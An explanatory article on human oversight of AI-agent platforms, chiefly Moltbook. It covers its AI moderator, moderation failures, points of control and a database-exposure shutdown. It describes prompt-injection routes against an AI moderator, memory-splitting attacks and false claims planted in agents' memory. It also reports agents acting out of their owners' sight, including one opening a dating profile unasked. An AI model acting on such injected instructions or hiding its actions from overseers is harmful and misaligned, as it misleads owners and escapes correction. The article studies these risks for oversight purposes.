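# Human oversight of platforms run by AI agents: bot moderation, kill switches and intervention

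## Agent-run platforms and the ways people can oversee them

An agent-run platform is an online service where AI agents produce the content and do some or all of the administration, while people mainly watch. An agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions by itself, such as posting, running code or sending messages. The best-known agent-run platform is Moltbook, a discussion forum that opened on 28 January 2026 and that Meta agreed to buy six weeks later. Similar platforms soon followed. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists agent counterparts of X, Stack Overflow, LinkedIn and Craigslist, a service through which agents hire people for physical errands, and a directory of more than 50 such sites.

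Several parties are involved in running these services. An agent's owner sets it up, runs it and pays for it. The operator is the person or company that runs the platform. The model provider is the company whose language model the agent calls over the internet. Oversight is difficult mostly because the operator of a forum like Moltbook controls the server but not the agents, which run on machines belonging to thousands of other people.

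### How an agent joins a forum and stays active

Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, a free program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025. The owner installs it on a computer or rented server, connects it to a language model and a messaging app, and gives it access to files, email and other accounts. The model then reads a block of text containing its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier actions, and produces a command. The program runs the command, returns the result to the model, and repeats the cycle.

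An owner signs an agent up to Moltbook by sending it one message. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) described the procedure two days after the launch in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. The message contains the address of a text file on Moltbook's server with instructions for agents. Following them, the agent saves that file and three companion files on the owner's machine and registers an account through Moltbook's API, an interface that lets programs send commands to the service. The server returns an API key, a secret string that identifies the agent from then on and that the service can cancel.

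The server also returns a link that the owner can use to claim the account. Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) explains that claiming requires a confirmed email address and a post on X with a verification code. To publish, the agent sends a title, a text and the name of a community. Moltbook may first reply with a "reverse captcha", a puzzle meant to be easy for a language model and hard for a person to solve quickly. People can get round it with a script that sends the puzzle to a model.

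A language model produces output only when something calls it, so a registered agent needs a trigger to stay active. OpenClaw provides one called the heartbeat, a timer that wakes the agent at intervals to carry out a list of standing tasks without anyone typing a prompt. Moltbook's January instruction file had each agent add a task to that list. If at least four hours had passed since its last visit, the agent was to fetch a fresh file from Moltbook's server, follow its instructions, and note the time. By October, the documentation recommended a visit every 30 minutes to check notifications, answer comments, read the feed and vote.

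Willison quickly saw that anyone who takes over the site can give new instructions to every agent that follows the routine. Other forum users can do this to a lesser extent through prompt injection, which means placing text where an agent will read it and mistake it for an instruction.

Owners see little of what their agents do on these platforms. Zhang and colleagues examined the January version of OpenClaw and found that the model processes a heartbeat run just as it would a message from the owner, but by default the chat window shows neither the prompt nor the actions that follow. If the agent concludes that nothing needs the owner's attention, it replies with a fixed code word, which the software recognises and hides. The owner then sees nothing, even if the agent read and answered several posts during the run. Jack Luo, a computer science student, set up his agent to try out agent platforms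 and learned only afterwards that it had opened a dating profile in his name and was screening matches.

### Moltbook from its launch to late 2026

Matt Schlicht, who runs the start-up Octane AI, wanted his AI agent to do more than manage to-do lists and email. According to Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?* (2026), he named it Clawd Clawderberg and told it to create a social network for bots. Techzine reports that the work took a single weekend of vibe coding, in which a person describes the software and a language model writes it. Schlicht announced that he had written none of the code. This matters for oversight because an operator has only the controls that a person or model has put into the code.

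Moltbook resembles Reddit. Agents write posts, comment on them and vote them up or down in topic communities called submolts. Each submolt has an owner and moderators, who can pin or feature posts and enforce local norms. The front page carries the line "Humans welcome to observe". Human visitors can read the site, but posting, commenting and voting are for agents only.

The barrier is easy to get past, though. A Wired reporter posted as an agent with some help from ChatGPT. Gal Nagli of the security firm Wiz told the Associated Press (carried in Fortune, 2026) that nobody could verify whether an agent or a person had written a given post.

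The main dates are these:

- 28 January 2026: Moltbook opens.
- 30 January: the front page counts 32,912 agents and 3,130 posts.
- 31 January: 404 Media reports that an open database lets anyone take control of the site's agents, and the forum goes offline for repairs.
- Early February: Engadget gives the totals as more than 1 million agents, 185,000 posts and 1.4 million comments. The reverse captcha follows later in the month.
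- 10 March: Meta announces that it has agreed to acquire the platform, as reported in Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026).
- Mid-March: new terms of service make users fully responsible for what their agents do, according to Digital Today, which relays Business Insider. Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr are due to start at Meta's Superintelligence Labs on 16 March, by the account in The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* (2026).
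- 1 October: Moltbook reports 2.92 million registered agents, of which 214,000, or 7.3%, have a verified human owner.

Meta did not disclose the price. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), it referred to new ways for agents "to work for people and businesses". Meta's Vishal Shah gave a more specific attraction in an internal post quoted by The Decoder, describing a registry in which agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". He also wrote that existing customers could keep using Moltbook temporarily. The forum was still busy in October, and on 6 November Charles and Gherman (2026) described it as still operating in *Quand les réseaux sociaux n’ont même plus besoin de nous*.

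It is hard to say how busy the platform is, since a registered account may never post. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, Garcia (2026), working with Giordano De Marzo and Andres Marin, found about 185,000 active agents behind more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments. Activity has also become more concentrated. Exame's reporters sampled 24,538 posts and found that ten accounts had written 52% of those from June to September, compared with 6% for the ten most active accounts in the viral phase. Posts about consciousness fell from 5.4% of the sample to 1.1%, while posts about agent engineering rose from 15.7% to 27.6%. The most upvoted topics in September included approvals that ought to expire and tool calls that stay queued after losing their authorisation.

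It is unclear how much of this the agents do on their own. According to Exame's summary of his preprint, Ning Li of Tsinghua University studied the first weeks and traced no viral phenomenon to an agent he could class as clearly autonomous. Exame's own data suggest heavy automation, but a person may still have chosen the subject of a post that a timer triggered. The degree of autonomy affects where oversight should start. If an owner's prompt is behind a run of bad posts, changing the prompt will do more than deleting the posts.

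### Moderation, kill switches and intervention

People can oversee an agent network through moderation, kill switches or intervention, which differ mainly in how much of the network's activity they stop.

Moderation removes content and accounts while the rest of the forum keeps running. It usually happens after publication, when other agents may already have read the post and acted on it. Moderators must also read as fast as agents write. On Moltbook, an AI moderator does part of that work, so a person who wants a post removed may depend on a program to do it.

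A kill switch lets a person halt an agent or a whole network at once. For example, an owner can shut down OpenClaw, and an operator can take the server offline or cancel every API key. Kill switches are valuable in an emergency because no one has to work out which post or account is at fault. But they also stop harmless activity, which gives an operator with paying customers or a growing audience reason to hesitate.

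Intervention means that a person corrects or approves a single action and the agent then carries on. Moltbook seems to have had an example of this from the start. According to mjtdev (2026), a personal newsletter and so not a very strong source, a human had to approve each request for a private chat between agents. Approving an action in advance can prevent harm that moderation would only clean up afterwards, but it takes human attention. An agent that visits every 30 minutes makes 48 visits a day, and an owner who had to approve every comment made on those visits would soon either stop reading them or switch the agent off.

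Rules can take over some of this work if something enforces them. A hard constraint is a limit that the platform's software enforces, such as a cap on posts per hour. Soft guidance is advice in an instruction file, which an agent may follow or ignore. The 30-minute visiting routine is soft guidance, and nothing breaks if an agent visits more or less often. Moltbook's documentation also gives a limit of one post every 30 minutes, which ought to be a hard constraint, but Exame's figures on the busiest accounts make it less clear whether the limit is enforced in practice.

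### Points of control

A point of control is a place where an agent network can be stopped. There are five, and each has its own reach.

| Point of control | Who holds it | What they can stop | What they cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's machine | The owner | One agent, or its visits to one platform | Other people's agents, and messages already sent |
| Platform | The operator | Any post or account, or the whole forum | The agents themselves, which run elsewhere |
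| Model provider | The company that supplies the model | Every agent that depends on its model | Agents on other companies' models or on a model the owner runs locally |
| Hosting company | The firm that rents out servers or databases | The whole site | The agents, and a copy of the site at another host |
| State | Regulators, courts, police | Whatever they can lawfully order the other four to stop | People and machines outside the jurisdiction |

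According to mjtdev, Vercel hosts Moltbook and Supabase supplies its database. Either company could make the forum unusable by withdrawing its service, though neither has any part in what the agents write. A model provider can cut off an agent on every platform where it is active, but OpenClaw works with models from several companies, so an owner who loses access to one can connect another. States have so far acted on owners more than on forums. In March 2026, for example, Chinese authorities restricted state enterprises and government agencies from running OpenClaw on office computers.

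### Four questions for any means of oversight

A documented control may not work when it is needed. To judge whether it will, it helps to ask who can see what is happening, who can act, how fast they can act, and what keeps running afterwards.

Visitors, owners and the operator of Moltbook each see different parts of what agents do. Visitors see public posts but not private messages, the prompts behind the posts or the owners' settings. An owner could in principle read a full transcript of the agent's session, though Zhang and colleagues doubt that many do. The operator sees the traffic of all accounts but not what an agent does on its owner's machine between visits.

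People who can see what agents are doing on a platform can't necessarily stop them. Only someone with access to one of the five points of control can do that, and that person may be asleep, unaware or unwilling. The faster agents post, the more they can do before someone intervenes. One account in Exame's sample averaged 410 posts a day, or about 17 an hour, so even a moderator who responds within an hour of the first bad post will have several to remove.

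The easiest of the four to forget is what keeps running after a shutdown. If a forum's operator shuts it down, each agent's heartbeat continues on its owner's machine. The visit to the forum fails, and the agent moves on to its other tasks. It also keeps what it has read. Zhang and colleagues built a replica of Moltbook, exposed OpenClaw agents to false claims there during heartbeat runs, and then questioned the agents in later sessions. The false claims reached long-term memory in up to 91% of cases and influenced behaviour across sessions in up to 76%. These figures come from the worst conditions tested on one version of the software, but they show that closing a forum does not undo its effects on the agents that read it.

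The human visitors whom Moltbook invites to observe cannot oversee the platform, because they see only part of what happens and cannot stop any of it. Exame's reporters found three accounts posting at regular intervals of about three minutes, although the forum's public limit is 48 posts a day. They could not establish whether the accounts had an authorised exemption or Moltbook had stopped applying the limit. Even if they had known, they could not have slowed the accounts down.

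Observation can still lead to oversight if the observer reaches someone with the power to intervene. Wiz's researchers had no authority over Moltbook when they found its database open in February, but they reported the fault to the operator, who fixed it within hours.

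## Moltbook's AI moderator

Clawd Clawderberg, the agent that built Moltbook, also became its moderator. In the forum's first days, when it had about 37,000 agents, Matt Schlicht told NBC News that he had put the agent in charge of running it. Euronews (2026) reports that the job included making announcements, welcoming new agents and moderating their conversations. In a longer excerpt from the interview, quoted in Mint's *What is Moltbook?*, Schlicht said that the agent was deleting spam and "shadow banning people if they're abusing the system", which means hiding an account's posts from others without telling its owner. He said that the agent did all this by itself and that he had "no idea" what it was doing.

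Mint's article wrongly names Peter Steinberger, the programmer behind OpenClaw, as Moltbook's developer, but Euronews describes the same interview in similar terms, so the substance seems reliable. The bigger problem is that Schlicht could say which powers he had given the agent but not how well it moderated, because he didn't follow what it did. He was also an enthusiast, whom Fortune (2026) describes as amazed by what such agents could do.

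According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, Schlicht ran Clawd Clawderberg with OpenClaw on a Mac mini he had bought for the purpose. He could presumably have switched it off at any time, but by his own account he wasn't watching closely enough to know when he should.

### Rules, records and appeals

*Form Without Function*, a 2026 University of Passau study by Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, describes a Moltbook rules file called rules.md that set posting limits and restricted what new accounts could do.

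Moltbook publishes a spam flag and a deletion status for posts and comments, according to *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026), which presents a dataset of the site's accounts and their interactions over 30 days. Anyone can therefore count the items Moltbook flagged and read those still online. But the fields that the two teams list do not include the reason for a decision, who made it, or a marker for shadow bans. A spam flag could come from Clawd Clawderberg, a simple filter or a person, so the figures below measure Moltbook's moderation as a whole rather than the work of one agent.

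It is less clear whether Moltbook had appeals or human review. Schlicht mentions neither in the remarks Mint quotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues refer to "limited report triage", meaning that someone or something sorted at least a few complaints, and they recommend sending the worst material to human reviewers. Their recommendation suggests human review was scarce, but doesn't prove there was none.

Schlicht's account also predates the sale to Meta, so it is weak evidence of who or what moderates the forum now. The March terms of service assign responsibility for bad posts but don't specify who removes them.

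### How much spam got through

The Passau study is the largest test of whether the moderation worked. Zerhoudi and colleagues wrote a crawler that collected public data from Moltbook for 40 days, from 27 January to 9 March 2026, the day before Meta announced the purchase. They gathered 1,312,238 posts and 6.7 million comments from 5,400 communities. About 120,000 accounts wrote the posts. The researchers measured how agents replied and voted, what they wrote about, and how their behaviour shifted when Moltbook changed its instruction files. They compared the results with published figures for human platforms such as Reddit.

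The study's data have gaps that affect any conclusions about moderation. Moltbook's API doesn't return long comment threads in full, and the data don't include private messages. The crawler may also have missed posts that a moderator deleted quickly, so the study probably understates how much Moltbook removed.

In this collection, 131,657 posts (10.0%) and 72,342 comments (1.1%) carried a spam flag. A high rate can mean that the moderator catches much of the spam or that there is a lot of it, so it helps to compare the flags with a type of spam that the researchers identified independently.

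Nearly two-thirds of all posts (831,889) were in a single community called m/general. Of these, 64.1% were automated commands for minting cryptocurrency tokens. Each was a short line of code naming a token and the amount to create, with nothing for a reader to discuss. There were about 533,000 of these token posts, four times the number of posts flagged as spam on the whole forum, so at least three-quarters of them went unflagged. They all followed much the same template, so a basic text filter could have found them without a language model.

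Moltbook's rules may not have counted these posts as spam at first, because the instructions did not ban cryptocurrency promotion in m/general until 14 February. Some of the failure therefore lies with whoever wrote the rules, or arose because nobody was there to write them sooner.

The early front page is harder to excuse, because a moderator that can't read everything on a busy forum can still check the top ten posts. On the first Saturday, the newsletter writer thezvi listed the top posts in order in *Welcome to Moltbook*. Four of the first eight promoted memecoins (cryptocurrencies built around a joke or a trend), and another was a test post with no comments.

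### Votes that filtered nothing

On forums like Reddit, users help the moderators by voting down posts they find bad or dishonest, and the software then shows those posts to fewer people. Moltbook copied this system, but its agents hardly ever voted anything down.

Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments, or one for every 6,200. Most comments received no votes, so the share of votes that agents cast as downvotes is a fairer measure. That share was about 0.1% on comments and 0.6% on posts, compared with 10 to 20% on Reddit, according to figures the study cites.

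Agents did not vote because they mostly followed the steps in their visiting routine, which for most of the period did not include voting. The lack of votes is therefore weak evidence about whether a language model can tell a good comment from a bad one when asked.

Upvotes were a poor guide as well. A post's length had almost no relation to its upvotes (a correlation of 0.06, where 0 means no match and 1 a perfect match). The account with the most karma, the score that Moltbook derives from votes, had about 235,000 points and only four posts. The preprint is sometimes inconsistent about karma, giving two different values for how unequally agents shared it. However, the downvote figures are simple counts, and they differ so much from Reddit's that small errors wouldn't change the conclusion.

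Votes can also work against a moderator if people use several accounts to push a post up. Mukherjee and colleagues looked for coordination by finding bursts in which a minimum number of different agents acted on the same item within a few minutes. Posts with bursts received about 500% more interaction in their first five days than similar posts without them, and they appeared more often in the feeds the researchers sampled. This is only a correlation, since an interesting post may attract many agents at once without any coordination, and the researchers warn that their labels for coordination are weak. But 98% of the bursts ended within a day, so a moderator who waits a day to investigate will usually find that the post has already received the extra attention.

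### How much harmful material stayed up

Some posts can do more damage than spam, especially on a forum whose readers may carry out instructions they find there, so Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted part of the collection by harmfulness. They started with 44,376 posts that two experts had labelled by hand. They ran these posts and about 2.5 million other items through an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each label, they calculated 20 typical points from the hand-labelled posts, then gave every other item the label of the point closest to it.

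In *When Agents Talk*, the company 10a Labs (2026) used similar categories but a different method. A language model classified 228,684 posts from Moltbook's first seventeen days. People then checked about 400 of the results, and a security expert reviewed the posts the model had marked as malicious.

| Category | Typical content | Zerhoudi and colleagues, posts and comments | 10a Labs, posts only |
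|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | Insults, harassment, hate speech | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| Manipulative | Fear appeals, demands for obedience | 17.3% | 12.9% |
| Malicious | Scams, theft of passwords, harmful commands | 7.2% | 1.5% |
| All three | | 27.6% | 18.3% |

The two studies found similar rates of toxic material, but their rates of malicious material differ by a factor of almost five. Part of the gap may come from the samples, as the Passau figures include comments, cover a longer period and apply to a filtered set that holds about 30% of the collected posts. The Passau method may also contribute, because it groups texts by similarity, so a post that warns about a scam can end up close to the scam itself. For malicious posts, the lower figure from 10a Labs is safer because an expert looked at them. It still amounts to 3,378 posts in seventeen days, or about 200 a day.

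"Manipulative" is the least certain category in the table. 10a Labs's human reviewers disagreed with the model most often on this category, and 10a Labs warns that the label may be applied too broadly. An agent that writes a dramatic manifesto about obedience isn't necessarily trying to manipulate anyone, so 27.6% is a poor estimate of how much a sensible moderator should have removed.

According to the Passau study, ten accounts wrote 141,258 of the harmful items, a fifth of the total. One of them wrote more than 7,000 items in the three harmful categories, which made up 99.1% of its output. Another repeated nearly identical text thousands of times. Together the ten received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. A moderator could have found them by counting items per account, and a ban or an effective posting limit would have reduced how much they could post. The study doesn't establish whether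 Moltbook eventually banned any of them, but Moltbook clearly didn't stop them early.

Comments were harder to police than posts. Only 19.9% of malicious comments appeared under malicious posts. Most of the rest were replies to more innocent material, so a moderator that checked only posts would have missed them.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also searched for leaked private data using simple text patterns. They found 1,237 distinct email addresses and a few strings that looked like access keys for services such as GitHub and Amazon's cloud. None of the keys they could test were valid, though some may have worked when the agents posted them. A platform could run the same search on each post before publishing it, which would use less computing power and be more reliable than asking an agent to notice the leak afterwards.

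### Whether agents moderated each other

The official moderator missed a lot, but the members might still have kept some order themselves. After the first weekend, Scott Alexander wondered in Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* whether agents could organise against spammers and create a good moderation policy. One hopeful sign was that the most upvoted post at the time was an agent's warning about security, according to The Decoder's *Moltbook is a human-free Reddit clone where AI agents discuss cybersecurity*. The agent pointed out that most agents install skills, the add-ons that give them new abilities, without reading the code.

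Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, argue that agents regulated one another. They analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by 14,490 agents, and looked at how agents reacted to posts that told others to do something.

Manik and Wang classed a post as "action-inducing" if it contained at least one term from a list of words and phrases common in instructions, including "run", "use", "do", "should", "must" and "how to". This covered 7,173 posts, or 18.4%. They also sorted comments by keywords, counting phrases such as "unsafe", "risky" or "don't do this" as norm enforcement and phrases such as "good idea" as endorsement. Most comments fitted neither group. Endorsement was more common than norm enforcement overall, but norm enforcement made up a larger share of the replies to action-inducing posts than of the replies to other posts. Manik and Wang interpret this as an early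 form of self-regulation.

The data are too weak to support that conclusion. A single "do" or "use" is enough for a post to be labelled action-inducing, so the 18.4% includes many posts that give no risky instructions, or no instructions at all. Longer posts are more likely to contain one of the words that trigger the label, and they also attract more replies. In the Passau data, posts that received a reaction averaged 147 words and ignored posts averaged 34. A difference in the replies could therefore come from length or subject rather than from risk. The abstract calls the difference significant, but the results section presents it in a chart and reports no statistical test.

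The keyword method for replies has a similar flaw. If an agent posts a warning about unsafe skills and another answers, "Yes, installing these is risky," the method counts the reply as norm enforcement, even though the second agent is agreeing with the first and not correcting anyone. Security discussions, where words like "run" and "risky" tend to appear together, would produce the same pattern that Manik and Wang found.

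Their sample also has only one comment for every seven posts, whereas the Passau collection has about five comments per post. They describe Moltbook as having no central moderation, even though Schlicht had already said that his agent was deleting posts and hiding accounts. If the moderator removed some of the worst instructions, the researchers could not see how other agents would have reacted to them.

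Zerhoudi and colleagues report no evidence that agents enforced norms, and their data suggest that warnings would have had little effect. They used a language model trained on human debates to compare comments with the messages they answered. It found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of cases and disagreement in only 0.01%, though the second figure may be too low because the model may have missed disagreement that agents express in unfamiliar ways. Stronger evidence is that in 91.4% of the threads with comments, the post's author never wrote anything further. An agent that never looks at the replies can't learn from a warning, and since the warning doesn't remove the post, later readers can still follow its instructions.

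On balance, the evidence supports the Passau reading. Some agents warned others, and an agent that read a warning before acting may have avoided a mistake. But nothing in either dataset suggests that these warnings led to the removal of bad posts or restrained the accounts that wrote them.

### Four accounts and a third of the comments

The clearest failure in the first weeks involved four accounts, EnronEnjoyer, WinWard, MilkMan and SlimeZone. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that they had written 131,399 of the 405,707 comments in its initial sample, or 32.4%. Almost all of those with a usable timestamp were posted on 5 February. The four accounts together averaged more than one comment per second that day, although Moltbook's instructions already limited each account to 100 comments a day.

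Li infers that one person controlled the accounts. There were 877 posts where at least two of them commented, a median of 12 seconds apart. They also chose similar posts, usually new ones with fewer than ten upvotes, where an early comment is easy to see. Their writing varied more than that of ordinary accounts, which makes a single operator somewhat less certain. But a script could produce that variety by using many different prompts, and the timing is hard to explain without some coordination.

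Li's evidence on coordination in general is stronger than that of the Passau researchers, who concluded that Moltbook had no bot farms. They found that 99.99% of the X accounts linked to agents controlled exactly one agent, but a person can open several X accounts. In their own data, 71.1% of the X accounts had neither a profile picture nor a description, as one would expect if many people had created accounts just to register agents. Li also cites Wiz, which found about 17,000 human owners behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. A moderator who bans one account may therefore hardly inconvenience the person behind it.

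The four accounts' share of comments fell from 32.1% to 0.5%, which Li attributes in the abstract to "platform intervention". That could mean a ban by the moderator, Clawd Clawderberg, a new technical limit or a decision by Schlicht. The person running the script may also have chosen to stop. Li's dates overlap, because the later period, when the share was 0.5%, also begins on 5 February, the day of the flood. If Moltbook intervened, it did so after the accounts had posted more than 100,000 comments. Other fast accounts were active at the same time, including one that wrote 8,337 comments in about ten hours, with a typical gap of 2.2 seconds.

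### Why an operator would use a bot

A human team would have struggled with this volume, and Schlicht had far fewer staff than the work required. The Passau collection averages about 200,000 posts and comments a day. If a moderator needed ten seconds for each, reading them all would take around 70 people working eight-hour shifts. On the busiest day in early February, agents wrote 2.2 million comments, which would have required more than 760 people.

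Speed is an even bigger obstacle. Half of the posts that received comments got their first one within 55 seconds, so a person would have to act in less than a minute to reach a post before other agents responded. 10a Labs recorded a burst of about 5,000 posts in one minute, which would take a person about 14 hours to read at ten seconds each. A program can check each post as it arrives, at any hour, and apply the same test to every post.

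These are good arguments for using software, but they don't show that it should make the final decision. People don't have to read every comment if a program can point them to the accounts that cause the most trouble. Reviewing the ten accounts responsible for a fifth of the harmful material in the Passau data would take one person an afternoon, and the four accounts in Li's study would take less. Zerhoudi and colleagues recommend roughly this approach, with classifiers sorting the material and queuing the worst cases for human reviewers. They labelled about 4,500 items a day as malicious, which five people could check at 30 seconds per item.

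The token posts and the comment flood also required little judgement to moderate. An enforced posting limit and a filter for a fixed text pattern would have stopped most of both, and users can't persuade either to make an exception. An operator who gives all moderation to one AI agent handles these simple cases with a less predictable tool. A language model is more useful for cases that depend on meaning, such as a polite post that asks agents to send their passwords to a stranger.

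### Errors that nobody notices

At this volume, even a good moderator will make many mistakes. A program that wrongly removed 1% of 200,000 items a day would make 2,000 mistakes daily. On a human forum, many of the people affected would complain, and the operator could learn from them that something was wrong.

Agents on Moltbook usually don't return to their own threads, and even an owner who checks would have trouble recognising a shadow ban. In the Passau data, 45.8% of posts received neither comments nor upvotes, so a post the moderator had hidden would look much like one that agents had ignored. The owner might rewrite the agent's prompt or switch models without learning that nobody could see the posts.

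Harmful posts that a moderator misses are easier to find than accounts it hides by mistake, because the posts stay online. Outside researchers could count unflagged token posts, but they couldn't count the accounts that Clawd Clawderberg had wrongly hidden. An operator who relies on public criticism will therefore hear mostly about missed spam and may make the moderator stricter, which adds to the errors that nobody reports. Mistakes by Wikipedia's anti-vandalism bot are easier to catch because its edits remain in a public history, where people can find and reverse them.

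Schlicht could have reduced the problem without reading the whole forum. A person checking 100 random removals a day would quickly notice a sudden rise in mistakes. This check requires a record of what the moderator removed and why, and someone with time to read it.

### A moderator that reads hostile text

A language model used as a moderator is vulnerable to prompt injection because it receives its instructions through the same channel as the posts it judges, including posts by people who want to get around it. A spammer could add a line to a post claiming that Moltbook's operator has approved the account, or telling the moderator to ban someone else. The model should treat that line as evidence about the post, but it may obey it instead.

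Li cites work by the Simula Research Laboratory, which found attempted prompt injections in 2.6% of the Moltbook content it examined. These were probably aimed at ordinary agents, but a moderator that reads everything would encounter them too.

The damage from a successful attack would depend on the moderator's powers. Platformer describes OpenClaw's risk with Willison's term "lethal trifecta", meaning that an agent can see private data, reads text from strangers and can send messages to the outside. Clawd Clawderberg ran on the same software and could also delete posts, hide accounts and make official announcements. An attacker who took control of it could silence critics or publish a false announcement that thousands of agents might follow. This argument is based on how the software works, not on a known attack against Moltbook's moderator.

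OpenClaw's long-term memory makes such an attack harder to trace. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks, quoted in Platformer, describe how an attacker can split an instruction into harmless-looking pieces that the agent saves at different times and later combines. Someone who checked only the last post the moderator read before a strange decision might find nothing wrong with it.

An operator can limit the damage by having one system judge posts and another act on them. A model reads each post and can return only a label, such as "spam" or "not spam". Ordinary software then handles the post according to its label. An attacker can still trick the model into mislabelling a post, but the model cannot ban a third party or make an announcement. Schlicht's description suggests that Moltbook instead had one agent that read the forum and held all the powers.

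### No one to appeal to

The owner of a wrongly banned agent needs to reach someone who can find out what happened and reverse the ban. An appeal to the program that made the decision is a weak safeguard. Clawd Clawderberg could have received a complaint and even reversed a ban, but whatever caused the first mistake might have caused it again. Such appeals also give spammers another chance to send the moderator persuasive text.

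An AI moderator can always produce an explanation for a ban when asked, but if nobody recorded the decision at the time, the explanation may be a plausible guess. A useful record would contain the post, the rule it broke and the moderator's instructions at the time. Some platforms are legally required to give users reasons for a removal, which seems hard to do without such a record.

Schlicht was still the obvious person to turn to, since he could restore a post or overrule his AI moderator. But he would first have had to find out what the moderator had done, and the owner of a shadow-banned agent would have had to notice the ban before asking him.

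## The 44-hour shutdown of Moltbook

Moltbook went offline for about two days at the end of January 2026, three days after its launch. A security fault caused the shutdown, not anything the agents had written. It is still useful for judging kill switches because thousands of agents stopped posting at the same time, while researchers were collecting data on the forum.

### An open database

Moltbook keeps its accounts, posts and private messages in a Supabase database. The code that the site sent to every visitor's browser contained a key to this database. Supabase intends such keys to be public. They only identify the project, and a set of rules known as row-level security decides which records a visitor can read or change. Moltbook had no such rules, so anyone who copied the key had the powers of an administrator.

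The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found the fault and told Schlicht. According to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*, O'Reilly then heard nothing for a day. The news site 404 Media confirmed the problem and made it public on 31 January in *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent*.

Researchers at Wiz independently found the same fault within minutes of starting to look around the site. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how they requested the names and API keys of three agents from the database and received them. They estimated that 4.75 million records were exposed.

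The most sensitive data were 1.5 million API keys, which covered every registered agent. Anyone with an agent's key could post and send messages as that agent. The database also held 35,000 email addresses, including 29,631 from people who had signed up for a planned developer product. Another table contained 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some included OpenAI keys in plain text, which a stranger could have used to run models at the owner's expense.

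Wiz could also edit any post, and changed one as a test. On a forum of agents this is worse than a leak, because an attacker could have replaced a popular post with harmful instructions, which would have reached other agents under a trusted name with all the original upvotes. Wiz describes no such attack, but warns that the fault may have made the posts, votes and karma scores from that period unreliable.

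### When the forum closed and reopened

Published accounts disagree about the dates. The table combines Wiz's log with the closing and reopening times in Li's *The Moltbook Illusion*.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 January, 17:35 | Moltbook goes offline, according to Li |
| 31 January, 21:48 | Wiz first contacts Moltbook |
| 31 January, 22:06 | Wiz reports the open database |
| 31 January, 23:29 | Moltbook secures the tables of agents and owners |
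| 1 February, 00:13 | Moltbook secures private messages and votes |
| 1 February, 00:31 | Wiz finds that strangers can still edit posts |
| 1 February, 00:44 | Moltbook blocks editing |
| 1 February, 00:50 | Wiz finds more open tables, including the 29,631 sign-ups |
| 1 February, 01:00 | Moltbook secures the remaining tables |
| 3 February, 13:25 | Moltbook reopens, according to Li |

According to the log, Moltbook fixed the fault just over three hours after Wiz made contact. The forum stayed closed for much longer. Some accounts date the discovery to February, probably because the findings came out on 2 February, when Fortune (2026) reported them.

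Li says the closure lasted about 44 hours, but the closing and reopening times he gives are almost 68 hours apart. The 44-hour figure works only if one of his dates is wrong by a day, so that Moltbook either closed on 1 February instead of 31 January or reopened on 2 February instead of 3 February. The earlier reopening is more likely, because his data include 101 comments dated 2 February from the four accounts behind the later comment flood.

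There is some evidence against this reading. *MoltNet* (2026), which combines several collections of Moltbook data, lists five that have data for 1 February, when the forum should have been silent if this reading is right. But that may be the date on which people ran their crawlers, not the date of the posts. Moltbook probably closed on 31 January and reopened on 2 February, and it was certainly open again by 3 February.

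O'Reilly's warning or 404 Media's article is more likely to have prompted the shutdown than the Wiz discovery that Li says forced it. Moltbook had already been offline for four hours, by Li's own timing, when Wiz first made contact.

If that closing time is right, Wiz could still edit posts about seven hours after the shutdown began, because closing the forum to agents had not closed the database behind it. An operator who wants to stop all activity has to block every route to the data, including any left open by accident.

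### The reset of every key

Securing the database stopped further copying, but anyone who had already copied the keys could still use them. Moltbook therefore cancelled every agent's API key before it reopened. If an owner did nothing, their agent still had its old key, and the server refused its requests.

Owners apparently couldn't have changed their agents' keys themselves. BeyondMachines' *Researcher Reports that AI Social Network Moltbook Leaks All AI Agent Authentication* advised them to do so "if that feature becomes available". An owner who feared a stranger was posting as their agent could switch the agent off, but the stranger would still have had a working key.

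### The shutdown as a natural experiment

Li used the shutdown to study how much of Moltbook's activity came from people prompting their agents. He treated it as a natural experiment, in which a researcher uses an outside event that affects some groups differently from others.

Li's method relies on the heartbeat timer. An agent that posts when its timer goes off should leave fairly even gaps between posts, while an agent whose owner prompts it whenever an idea comes up should leave uneven ones. Li measures how uneven the gaps are with the coefficient of variation, which is their standard deviation (how far they typically lie from their mean) divided by their mean.

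Suppose that two agents each publish six posts in 20 hours:

- The first leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours. The mean is 4 hours and the standard deviation is 0.63, so the coefficient is 0.63 ÷ 4 = 0.16.
- The second leaves gaps of 1, 1, 2, 1 and 15 hours. The mean is again 4 hours, but the standard deviation is 5.51, so the coefficient is 5.51 ÷ 4 = 1.38.

Li classes agents below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1 as human-influenced, and those in between as mixed. The first agent would count as autonomous and the second as human-influenced, although they post equally often.

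Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular posters, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that agents under human direction returned first, and that his measure therefore detects human influence.

### Why the result is weaker than it looks

The reset could have produced much of this result by itself. Even if its timer still wakes it, an agent with a cancelled key can't return to the forum until someone notices the problem, gets a new key and saves it on the agent's machine. The first agents back were therefore bound to be those with attentive owners. Such owners may also prompt their agents more often, which would fit Li's interpretation, but an owner can replace a key promptly and then leave every post to the timer.

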